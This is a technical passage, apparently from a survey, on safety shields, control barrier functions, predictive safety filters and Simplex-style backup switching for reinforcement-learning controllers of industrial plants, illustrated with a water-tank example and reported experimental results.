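A shield that replaces actions during training also makes it unclear which action to credit with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the proposed unsafe action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the plant carried out. With either of the first two approaches, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

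### Cells and samples

A real tank's level varies continuously, and a hybrid system has several continuous variables as well as its modes. The usual solution is to divide the continuous variables into cells and play the game on those. To be safe, the model must include every cell that the plant could reach from any point in the current one. When overflow is the danger, the model must therefore treat the tank's level as if it were at the top edge of its cell.

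| Height of each cell | Number of safe states | Highest accepted level, valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 270 | 3.40 m |
| 5 cm | 540 | 3.55 m |
| 1 cm | 2,700 | 3.61 m |
| Exact calculation | – | 3.625 m |

Coarse cells make the shield more cautious but never unsafe, provided the list of transitions is complete. For the tank, this list is easy to complete because the highest level and the highest inflow always give the worst case. In a hybrid system, the worst case may lie anywhere in the cell, and computing the reachable cells exactly is undecidable, as described earlier.

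Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling. They pick n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate the plant from each point until the next decision, and record the cells where the simulations end. They treat random quantities as extra dimensions to sample, or set them to their worst value if it is known. The program then solves the game as before.

Only the list of transitions is approximate, but it can omit transitions that are possible, so the shield may allow unsafe actions. No number of simulations can show that a transition is impossible. For example, if an engineer sampled only the bottom edge of each 5 cm cell in the tank, the shield would accept levels up to 3.70 m with the valve shut, and from just below 3.70 m the tank can reach 4.07 m.

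Their main test was the bouncing ball described earlier, which must never come to rest. They let a controller choose at random among the actions that each shield permitted, which tests the shield harder than a trained policy that mostly behaves well would. The rigorous method in the last row uses JuliaReach, a program that computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

| Method | Cells | Computing time | Result |
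|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 1 min 50 s | An unsafe run |
| Sampling, 4 points | 0.9 million | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| Sampling, 4 points | 3.6 million | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| Rigorous method | 3.6 million | 41 h | Safe by construction |

With 0.9 million cells, the rigorous method found no safe strategy. The two methods largely agreed on the finer grid, which suggests that the sampled shield is close to correct there.

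The test ran a million episodes of up to two minutes each, and none was unsafe. This result supports a failure chance below about 5 in a million per episode, with 99% confidence. At thirty episodes an hour, that limit is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, or 14 times the rate HSE allows an ordinary control system to claim. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

Brorholt and colleagues also simulated two industrial cases. In one, an oil pump must keep the volume in a storage vessel between two limits and stay off for two seconds whenever it stops. Computing the shield with four sample points per dimension took almost five and a half hours, and testing found no violations.

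The other case, a converter that raises 10 volts to 15, was more worrying. With coarse cells and two sample points, the program found a shield in 41 seconds. With three or four points, it found that no safe strategy existed from the starting state. The first shield apparently existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions. It still passed its statistical test, so an engineer who stopped there would have had no warning of the problem. Using finer cells solved it.

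### Accepting a small risk

Some plants cannot be made perfectly safe, because there is always a chance that a valve will stick. If the model allows for that possibility at every step, the opponent can make the valve stick every time, and the winning region may be empty. A probabilistic shield instead assigns a probability to each transition. It allows an action if the chance of a violation within some number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested an early version on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, and reported fewer violations and better performance than without a shield.

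The check assumes "the safest possible behaviour afterwards", but the policy may not behave that way. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the policy takes a fresh 1% risk of overflow at every step. Each action passes the check because the controller could avoid any further risk from then on. After an hour, or 360 steps, the probability that the tank has overflowed is 97%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines what such shields guarantee. One common type, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor or amount. In a simulated power-management task with a failure limit of 1%, a δ-shield let every action through, and the controller failed 47.9% of the time, the same rate as with no shield. The designer could choose a stricter δ, but the method does not specify which value would meet the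 limit.

They also prove that no shield can always keep failures within the limit without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose a plant starts each day in condition A or condition B with equal probability, the failure limit is 50%, and in both conditions some tempting action leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the tempting action only in A fails on half of all days, which the limit permits, and so does a policy that takes it only in B. A shield that never interferes with either policy must allow the action in both conditions, but then a policy that always takes it fails every day. Similar examples exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The conflict disappears at a limit of zero, which is why the original shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

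Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not occur. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can let risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations. It always keeps risk within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as strict as a shield that allows no risk.

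The most useful compromise starts with the strict shield and adds permitted actions one at a time, drawing them from recorded operation. After each addition, a program checks that even the worst policy the shield now allows would stay within the limit. The shield is called saturated once no policy can be added safely. In the power-management task, a version that learned between runs kept failures at 1.0%. It answered at least 700 queries a second on every test problem, while the tank task requires only one every ten seconds.

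For hazardous plants, though, a saturating shield may allow only slightly more actions than a strict one. In one drone-delivery task, the strict shield allowed 21% of a reckless policy's choices. The saturating shield built from recorded data allowed 66% when the designers accepted a 20% chance of a crash, but only 22% when they accepted 1%. Designers of a chemical plant would accept a much smaller risk than either.

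*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits accumulated risk by giving each step its own risk budget, with the budgets adding up to the total limit. The controller learns a task policy and a recovery policy that minimises the chance of ever breaking the rule. The shield allows a task action only if the recovery policy could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's budget.

If the limit for the tank is one overflow in 1,000 day-long runs, each of the 8,640 steps in a run is allowed a risk of about one in 8.6 million. With a known model, the shield can calculate risks that small and guarantee the limit from the start of training. RECREG can also estimate the risks from a learned model, or learn them directly without a model, but the guarantees then become statistical or hold only once learning has converged. A learned estimate is unlikely to be accurate to one part in 8.6 million.

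### When the model is wrong

A shield needs a model of the plant, which is the usual objection to shields. The model can be much cruder than a simulator because it only has to bound what the plant might do, but those bounds have to be right. If the inflow reaches 0.035 m³/s instead of the assumed 0.03, a tank at 3.625 m with its valve shut rises to 4.15 m even though the shield works as designed.

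In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the plant does something that the model rules out, the game counts it as a win for the controller, because no shield could be expected to handle it. This is mathematically reasonable, but it means that the guarantee ends when the plant departs from the model. A stuck level gauge is just as bad. If it is stuck at 2.5 m, the shield looks up 2.5 m in its table and allows almost every action, whatever the true level.

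Probabilistic shields also need correct probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. If a valve opens in all 100 trials, the obvious estimate of its failure probability is zero, but 100 trials are too few to rule out a probability of 2.9%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval that reflects the amount of data. The shield must meet the safety limit for the worst combination of probabilities within those intervals.

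They compared the robust shields with shields built from plain estimates on variants of three simulated tasks. With small or moderate amounts of data, the plain shields often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met it but led to lower rewards. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than the experiments are.

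The proof holds with 95% confidence, but the data behind it would be hard to collect on a real plant. The tank's 2,700 states and three actions make 8,100 combinations. Trying each one 1,000 times, at ten seconds a trial, would take more than two and a half years, and many of the trials would have to start just below the overflow level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator instead, so the confidence intervals do not account for differences between the simulator and a real plant.

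*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) goes further and builds an approximate model while the policy is still training. This removes the need for a model at the start, but the shield cannot block a danger it has not yet learned about. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real plant some accidents would have to happen before the shield could prevent similar ones.

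### Proofs instead of tables

Tables also grow exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the cell size quadruples the number of cells for a plant with two continuous variables, and multiplies it by about a thousand for a plant with ten. Engineers can shrink the table by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as energy prices or product quality, and Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states. The table for the earlier ten-variable plant, with its 10²⁶ combinations, would still be far too large to compute unless most of the variables had no effect on safety.

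Sometimes a formula can replace the table. For the tank's upper limit, let k be the number of valve steps by which the proposed outflow falls short of 0.03 m³/s. The shield can allow the proposal whenever

level + 0.0125 × k × (k + 1) ≤ 4

Holding the valve shut gives k = 6, so it is safe up to 3.475 m. Opening it by one position gives k = 5, which is safe up to 3.625 m. These limits match the earlier results without any cells or rounding.

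Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), obtain formulas of this kind from computer-checked proofs about hybrid systems. An engineer describes the plant with differential equations, specifies a controller that may choose among several actions, and proves that every permitted choice is safe. A program then turns the proof into one check that restricts the learning algorithm to the actions proved safe and another that compares each observed change in the plant with the equations.

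On the tank, the second check would detect the excessive inflow after one step, because the level would rise by 0.15 m when the model allows at most 0.125 m. But if the tank started at 3.625 m, the valve could no longer prevent an overflow by then. After a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the learner try any action, and in their experiments the learner earns rewards for returning to conditions that the model describes. On a hazardous plant, closing the feed would be wiser.

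Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the proof contain unknown quantities. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point e. In the basic version it may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

where x is its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the time until the next decision. The first terms give its position after accelerating for one more period, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with both rates at 1 m/s² and one second between decisions, the train needs 241 m of clear track. In the adaptive version, nobody knows exactly how strongly the train responds to commands. The shield starts with cautious bounds on the response and tightens them as measurements come in.

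The same could be done for a worn valve on the tank. If engineers know only that it passes between 80% and 100% of the commanded flow, the highest safe level with the valve shut is 3.51 m. Once measurements show that it passes at least 95%, the limit rises to about 3.60 m. Feng and colleagues require a proof that tighter bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and they account for the chance that noisy measurements cause errors in the shield. However, their train example treats the unknown response as constant, so a valve that kept wearing after the measurements would need a model that included the wear.

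Proofs take expert work, and not every plant has a convenient formula. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) automates the process for plants with linear equations. The method generates a family of simple controllers and searches for a schedule of them that keeps the plant safe. At each step, the shield checks which states the network's action could lead to. If any might be outside those the simple controllers can handle, the shield uses these controllers instead. The method worked on systems with more than 800 dimensions. It requires bounded noise, and it can handle a nonlinear plant only by approximating it with linear equations and counting the approximation error as extra noise.

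### What caution costs

Shields are designed for the worst case, so they can block actions that would almost always be safe. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone flying among buildings in wind that sometimes pushed it off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a longer route. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

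The shield limits the tank level to 3.625 m only when the valve is shut. When the valve is already passing 0.02 m³/s, the shield allows levels up to 3.975 m, so a policy can still keep the tank nearly full if it keeps the valve partly open. An ordinary interlock that measured only the level would have to apply the 3.625 m limit all the time to give the same protection.

The more important choice is how large a disturbance to plan for. If the engineers assume a maximum inflow of 0.035 m³/s instead of 0.03, the limit with the valve shut drops from 3.625 to 3.475 m. At 0.04 it drops to 3.30 m. At 0.045 the inflow can exceed the valve's capacity, so the program removes every state and no shield exists. The tank then needs a bigger valve or a way to cut off the feed.

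## How do barrier functions and predictive filters correct actions in continuous systems?

A shield's table grows exponentially with the number of variables, so shields suit plants whose safety depends on only a few variables. Barrier functions and predictive filters avoid the table by working with continuous values directly. Both are used in safety filters, which check each action the policy proposes against a model of the plant and replace any unsafe action, usually with the safe action closest to it.

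### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A barrier function h measures how far the plant is from danger. It is positive inside the set it protects, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the tank's upper limit, it can simply be

h = 4 − level

A filter that acts in steps allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ h(state) − α(h(state))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(h) ≤ h. A common choice is a fixed fraction of the margin. If the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step, it can get smaller and smaller but never become negative.

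At 3.9 m the tank's margin is 0.1 m, so the next margin must be at least 0.08 m and the next level at most 3.92 m. With the fast valve and full inflow, this requires

3.9 + 5 × (0.03 − outflow) ≤ 3.92

so the valve must pass at least 0.026 m³/s. Merely staying below 4 m for one more step would take only 0.01.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − proposed action)²

subject to the barrier condition and the valve's limits

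If the policy proposes 0.015 m³/s, the filter sends 0.026 m³/s to the valve. It leaves a proposal of 0.035 m³/s unchanged. On a plant with many valves and pumps, solving the same problem gives the permitted combination of settings closest to the one the policy proposed.

The 20% rule acts earlier than a one-step check. If a faulty policy keeps the valve shut at full inflow, the one-step check does nothing until the level passes 3.85 m, and may then have to open the valve from 0 to 0.03 in a single step. The barrier filter starts at 3.25 m and opens the valve gradually, while the level rises through 3.40, 3.52 and 3.62 m and approaches 4 m without reaching it. However, the filter also interferes with a good policy that has a reason to let the level rise quickly at 3.5 m.

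In continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which the margin changes. For a plant that follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, it is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate of change of the margin under action u. If the tank's margin may shrink at up to 2% of its value per second, the valve must again pass 0.026 m³/s at 3.9 m. Because the condition is linear in u, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early account of the method.

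A real controller acts only at intervals, and the continuous condition can fail between actions. Suppose the designers allow the margin to shrink by 20% per second, but the controller sets the valve only every 10 seconds. At 3.925 m, the condition permits a shut valve because the margin is shrinking at 0.015 m per second, exactly the maximum rate allowed. By the next decision, the level has risen to 4.075 m, which is above the 4 m limit.

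### Finding a function that works

The function 4 − level works only because the fast valve can reach any position at once. The slow valve from the previous section can change its flow by only 0.005 m³/s per step. At 3.25 m with full inflow, the 20% rule still permits a shut valve. One step later the level is 3.40 m and the rule requires a flow of 0.006 m³/s, but the valve can reach only 0.005 m³/s. The optimisation then has no solution, so the filter has no action to send. Opening the valve as fast as possible would still keep the level below the 4 m limit, with a peak of 3.775 m.

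*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts between safety and actuator limits in advance for plants described by linear equations. Some of the conflicts remain no matter which α the designers choose.

For the slow valve, the barrier function has to include the valve's position. One function that works is 4 m minus the peak level the tank would reach if the valve opened as fast as possible at full inflow. With the valve shut, this function is zero at 3.625 m, the same as the shield's limit. In general, a valid barrier function describes a control-invariant set, so finding one is as hard as finding such a set. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) says that barrier functions usually protect a smaller set than the largest possible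 one and are difficult to construct for nonlinear plants.

A valid barrier function can still produce poor control. The faulty policy above keeps the tank just under 4 m for as long as the high inflow lasts, which is safe but not very useful. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses several such side effects, in which a filtered system settles in an unintended state, cycles endlessly or drifts away without limit.

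### Lyapunov functions and cautious exploration

To show that a plant also reaches its target, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose that, for some constant c, V decreases at every step from every state where V is at most c, except the target itself. A plant that starts in this region, called a region of attraction, stays there and converges to the target.

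The proportional controller described earlier, which passes 0.02 m³/s at 2.5 m and another 0.02 for every metre above it, has a simple Lyapunov function:

V = (level − 2.5)²

With an inflow of 0.02, each step reduces the distance to 2.5 m by 10%, so V falls by 19%. This holds between 1.5 and 3.5 m, where the valve is not at either end of its range. Checking single steps is enough, so simulating every possible run is unnecessary.

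Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used this idea to let a learning algorithm explore without losing control of the plant. They start with a policy that is known to be stable in a small region, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near existing measurements and large far from them. A state and action count as safe only if V decreases even in the pessimistic case:

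V(predicted next state) + L × β × σ < V(state) − m

Here σ is the uncertainty, β scales it so that the interval contains the true next state with a chosen probability, and L is the steepest slope of V. The margin m accounts for states between the grid points where the computer checks the condition.

The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest region of attraction that passes this test. It then tries informative actions inside that region, adds the results to the model and repeats. As the uncertainty shrinks, more states pass and the region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with the chosen probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one. In their experiments, the algorithm improved a neural network policy for balancing a simulated pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

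The value function from reinforcement learning is a convenient candidate for a Lyapunov function. It measures the total future cost under a policy, which falls at each step if every state except the target has a positive cost.

The assumptions are hard to meet in an industrial plant. The plant must be deterministic and its dynamics continuous, which rules out a tank whose pump starts ten seconds later because of a one-millimetre difference in level. Someone must also supply an initial safe policy. Finally, the statistical model's uncertainty intervals must be correct even in regions with no data. This is probably the hardest assumption to check, because the data that would reveal an error are missing.

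### Checking that a way back exists

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for a function that covers the whole plant. Before it applies an action, it checks that a safe trajectory from the next state still exists. Schoellig and colleagues write the check as a planning problem:

minimise (first action − proposed action)²

subject to three conditions:

- the predicted states follow the plant's model
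- every predicted state and action respects the limits for the next T steps
- the last predicted state lies in a terminal set, where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe

For the tank's upper limit, the terminal set can contain every state in which the level is at most 4 m and the valve passes at least 0.03 m³/s, because the level cannot rise while the valve stays that far open. Suppose the slow valve is shut at 3.5 m and the policy proposes to leave it shut. The level could reach 3.65 m by the next step, and would then rise another 0.375 m, to 4.025 m, even if the valve opened at full speed. The filter calculates that opening the valve to 0.00083 m³/s now is enough, provided it opens at full speed afterwards. It applies that small correction, measures the level again and solves a new problem.

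The filter may fail to find a new plan. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) handles this by shortening the horizon step by step, so the plant can follow the rest of the last successful plan to the terminal set. That plan is still safe if the model is right.

Schoellig and colleagues compare predictive filters with barrier functions and with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the largest possible safe set by working backwards from the forbidden states.

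| Method | Before operation | At each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Calculate the largest safe set on a grid; cost grows exponentially with the number of variables | Look up a value |
| Barrier function | Find a function and prove that it is valid | Solve a small one-step problem |
| Predictive filter | Find a small terminal set | Plan T steps ahead |

A predictive filter often has enough time to plan ahead when a process needs one decision every ten seconds, but this is harder on a small embedded computer that controls a fast machine. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, therefore tried to make the filter unnecessary after training. They reduce the controller's reward whenever the filter changes an action, and prove that the best policy under this rule is safe without the filter.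 The proof applies to plants with known linear equations, and training may not reach the best policy in practice.

During training, their filter allows a small probability ε of an unsafe state at each step, so the expected number of unsafe states over N steps is at most ε × N. For the tank, an ε of 0.001 would allow more than eight unsafe states a day on average. In their drone simulation, they shrank the safe set slightly as an extra precaution and had no violations in a million steps.

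### A learned recovery policy

Yun and colleagues based their method on a different kind of filter, the backup barrier function. It requires a fixed recovery policy, and it treats a state as safe if a simulation shows that policy returning the plant to a small region proven safe, without breaking a limit on the way.

The tank with the slow valve shows how this works, provided the inflow is known to be exactly 0.02 m³/s. With the valve also at 0.02, the level never changes, so every such state between 1 and 4 m is safe for ever. These states form the base set. The recovery policy moves the valve towards 0.02 as fast as it can. If the valve is shut, this takes four steps and raises the level by 0.15 m, so a tank with a shut valve is recoverable up to 3.85 m. All recoverable states together form a control-invariant set, but nobody has to calculate it. The computer simulates the recovery from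 the current state and takes

h = the smaller of the lowest safety margin on the way and the margin inside the base set at the end

Only the base set and its controller need a proof. Everywhere else, the recovery policy can be an unverified neural network, because the filter tests it by simulation from the plant's current state. A bad recovery policy shrinks the protected set, which reduces performance but doesn't make the filter unsafe.

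Yun and colleagues first train the recovery policy. A run that safely reaches the base set after N steps scores βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, and any other run scores zero, so the policy learns to return safely and quickly. They then train the policy that performs the task. Its last layer is the filter, which projects each proposed action onto the nearest permitted one. This layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the network's weights affects the corrected action.

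The harder of the two main tests used a simulated drone with ten state variables describing its position (three), velocity (three) and orientation (four). The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. Perfect tracking was therefore impossible, and the best safe controller would leave the path as little as possible. Each method was trained ten times, with 1,000 test flights after each training run.

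| Method | How it treats the ceiling | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large penalty | Subtracts points during training | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Higher-order barrier function | Uses a formula that limits thrust | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | Simulates a recovery and switches to it if needed | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Yun and colleagues, conventional recovery | Uses a backup barrier function | 100% | 1.34 m |
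| Yun and colleagues, learned recovery | Uses a backup barrier function | 100% | 0.59 m |

The higher-order barrier function did badly because tilting the drone affects its height only after the tilt has redirected the thrust. The function could correct the thrust but did not use the drone's ability to turn, while a simulated recovery includes both thrust and turning.

The learned recovery policy helped because it could rescue the drone from more states. It recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the conventional policy. For those near the ceiling, the rates were 69% and 36%, respectively. On the simpler vehicle task, with a longer recovery time, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set in the slice examined.

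Removing the filter after training reduced the share of safe flights to zero. The policy had learned to rely on the filter, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues aim for a policy that does not. A plant that used this design would have to treat the filter as essential equipment and stop or hand over control if the filter failed.

The computing requirements are modest. Training took about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls increased the number of inequalities in the filter from 110 to 312, but raised the decision time to only 0.82 milliseconds.

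The guarantee holds only if the plant's equations are known exactly, there are no random disturbances, and the system starts inside the recoverable set. The simulated drone obeyed the same equations that the filter used, so the 10,000 safe flights could not reveal an error in those equations. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware as future work. The controller trained with the large penalty and no filter came within 0.1 percentage points of perfect safety, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres. The guarantee therefore made little practical difference to safety on this drone, although the method halved the tracking error.

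### When the model is wrong by a known amount

If the true inflow is 0.005 m³/s higher than each method assumes and the policy does not compensate, the guarantees fail in different ways.

| Method on the tank | Assumed inflow | Result with 0.005 more |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function, proportional controller | 0.02 | Level settles at 2.75 m instead of 2.5 m |
| Barrier function, 20% rule, fast valve | At most 0.03 | Level creeps up to 4.125 m |
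| Predictive filter, slow valve | At most 0.03 | Level reaches 4.15 m from the worst permitted state |
| Backup barrier function, slow valve | Exactly 0.02 | Level reaches 4.10 m after four steps and keeps rising by 2.5 cm a step |

The first row is an example of input-to-state stability. Schoellig and colleagues treat model errors as a disturbance, and the guarantee then has one part that fades and one that remains. For the tank, the distance from 2.5 m after k steps is at most

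0.9ᵏ × initial distance + 50 × largest error in the inflow

provided the valve stays within its range. The controller no longer promises to reach the setpoint, but it does promise to get within a known distance of it.

Barrier functions have a similar property, and Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to plants whose equations are perturbed. If the filter keeps applying its formula above 4 m, the tank's overshoot is at most

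5 × error in the inflow ÷ permitted fraction per step

A cautious 20% rule gives an overshoot of 12.5 cm, compared with 2.5 cm for the one-step check, which allows the whole margin to be used up in a single step. But the cautious rule slows the approach, which gives an operator or a shutdown system more time. Starting from 3.25 m with a policy that commands the valve shut, the level passes 4 m after 90 seconds, instead of 50 with the one-step check.

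Designers can restore the original guarantee if they know the largest possible error. For the barrier filter, they assume an inflow of 0.035, and the filter then starts to act at 3.125 m instead of 3.25 m. For a predictive filter, they lower the level limit with each step of the plan. An error of 0.005 can add 2.5 cm per step, so the plan must stay below 3.975 m after one step, 3.95 m after two, and so on. The highest permitted level with the slow valve shut then falls from 3.625 to 3.475 m, the same limit as for a shield that assumes an inflow of 0.035. Distant steps need the most tightening, so a long horizon and a poor model together can leave no permitted plan.

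If the error exceeds the assumed bound, a predictive filter may have no solution when the plant needs correcting. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that permits but penalises constraint violations, so it always has a solution. If its model is correct from then on, it steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. The plant may still violate its safety limits before it recovers, for example by letting a tank overflow.

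The backup barrier function performs worst here because its recovery ends with the valve at 0.02, the setting that was supposed to balance the inflow. A base controller that also measured the level would stop it from rising, but Yun and colleagues' proof would still not cover the error.

### Plants without known equations

Engineers sometimes have records of a plant's behaviour but no equations for it, and no bound on the error of a model fitted to those records. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict the plant's next state. They then estimate a bound on its error from further data using conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't assume the errors follow a particular distribution.

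They record 1,000 new runs of the plant under the finished policy, compare them with the network's predictions, and find an error band wide enough for about 90% of runs to stay inside it throughout. They then draw 2,000 new starting states, predict a run from each and widen every prediction by the band. A starting state passes if no part of the widened prediction touches a forbidden state. With N starting states, a band that misses a fraction α of runs and a statistical error probability δ, the probability of a safe run is at least

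(share that passes − √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, even if all 2,000 starting states pass. This is far too low for a hazardous process. Proving 99.9% with the same formula would take at least 3,000 recorded runs and about 40 million starting states, if the permitted 0.1% shortfall is split equally among the three factors. The starting states need only computation, but the runs have to come from the plant or a simulator that matches it.

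The formula also assumes that the error band's 90% guarantee holds for each starting state, whereas conformal prediction ordinarily guarantees 90% only on average over starting states. The difference matters little here, because subtracting the probabilities of a missed error and an unverified start from 1 requires only the average guarantee and still gives about 83%.

The guarantee also covers a limited number of steps. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, Ma and colleagues' policies kept a high guaranteed probability through at least 50 steps, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. On the tank, 50 steps would be just over eight minutes. Two of the competing methods had long guarantees on simulated drones, but only because the drones had learned to stay in place, which earned almost no reward.

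If the valve wears after the 1,000 runs, the error band no longer describes the plant, and the 83% figure is no longer justified. Operators can't use the formula to work out how far the true probability has fallen, so they would have to record new runs and calculate a new band.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use data to find a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the plant inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their calculation needs known features in which the transition probabilities are linear, and independent data for each stage. They point out that their proof does not automatically cover a filter that keeps updating its set from the same growing dataset, although most engineers would want to use the method this way.

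Other methods do not provide this guarantee. Ju and colleagues, whose walking robot learned to need fewer corrections, train a network to predict whether the robot will be upright several steps later. They argue that checking a barrier condition only one step ahead is not enough for walking, because a badly placed foot may not cause a fall until several steps later. Their filter corrects an action if it would lower the predicted safety too much, and it needs no equations for the robot. In simulation, the filter reduced falls under pushes and on rough ground, but its reliability depends on how accurate the network's predictions are.

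### Repairing a certificate

A proof of safety can also become invalid when the safety limits change. For example, after an inspection finds a weak weld, the tank's level may have to stay below 3.2 m. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update the proof without starting again.

Their method uses a barrier certificate, which proves that a particular policy is safe without correcting its actions. The certificate is a function B, here a neural network, that meets three conditions:

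- B ≤ 0 in every starting state
- B > 0 in every forbidden state
- B(next state) ≤ λ × B(state) in every other state, where λ is between 0 and 1

If the barrier certificate B starts at or below zero, it cannot become positive, so the plant never reaches a forbidden state under the policy. When a new forbidden region appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it and leave the policy and certificate unchanged outside the box. Inside, they try three repairs in order. The first changes only the last layer of the certificate's network by solving a single linear program. The second also adjusts the policy, and the third retrains both within the box. Finally, a program checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the plant can enter or leave the box.

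The tests added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small simulated systems, and the method repaired the certificate every time. The average reward was 16.2% lower after all five repairs. Retraining everything failed to finish within two hours in most cases. It finished in only three cases, where the repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, an average of 17.3.

The first repair on a pendulum took more than 15 minutes because the first two attempts failed and the computer had to retrain both networks inside the box. Repairs for later obstacles took less than a minute and a half each because the program could reuse the repaired certificate. On two of the systems, a box 40% smaller than the default made the repair fail, and one 40% larger required retraining. A chemical plant could often wait 15 minutes for a new proof if something other than the unproven policy controlled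 it in the meantime.

The plant must stay the same throughout, and the computer must know the plant's equations. A new limit at 3.2 m meets the first requirement, but a worn valve does not, because it changes the next state across the plant's whole range. The third condition would then have to hold for the worn valve at every level, including those outside the box.

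## When should control pass to a trusted backup controller?

Shields and filters correct a learned controller one action at a time. A simpler arrangement is to hand full control to a controller that engineers already trust when the plant gets close to danger. The handover must happen while the trusted controller can still prevent an accident, so designers must work out the last moment at which it is safe to switch.

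The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three components: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller acts. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software on running systems, and have more recently used it with deep learning.

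### The switching test

The monitor relies on the backup's recoverable region R, the states from which the backup can take over and keep the plant safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) defines R as the largest control-invariant set that the plant never leaves under the backup's actions.

The monitor accepts the network's action a in state s only if the next state f(s, a, w) lies in R for every disturbance w within the assumed range. Otherwise the backup takes over. A plant that starts in R then stays in R, because every network action that is applied has passed this test and the backup's actions keep the plant in R by definition. This holds for any network, even one that picks actions at random.

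In the tank with the slower valve, the valve's flow can change by only 0.005 m³/s per step. The backup opens the valve as fast as it can to 0.03 m³/s and leaves it there. With the valve shut, R ends at 3.625 m, the same limit as for the shield. If the level is 3.55 m and the network proposes to keep the valve shut, the next level at full inflow would be 3.70 m. Even if the backup took over then, the level would peak at 4.075 m. Control must therefore pass to the backup at 3.55 m, which limits the peak to 3.925 m.

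R depends on the backup as well as the plant. If the backup opened the valve at half speed to protect downstream equipment from a surge, the level would rise by 0.75 m during the recovery and R would end at 3.25 m. The network could then hold the valve shut only up to 3.10 m, instead of 3.475 m, even if the backup never took over.

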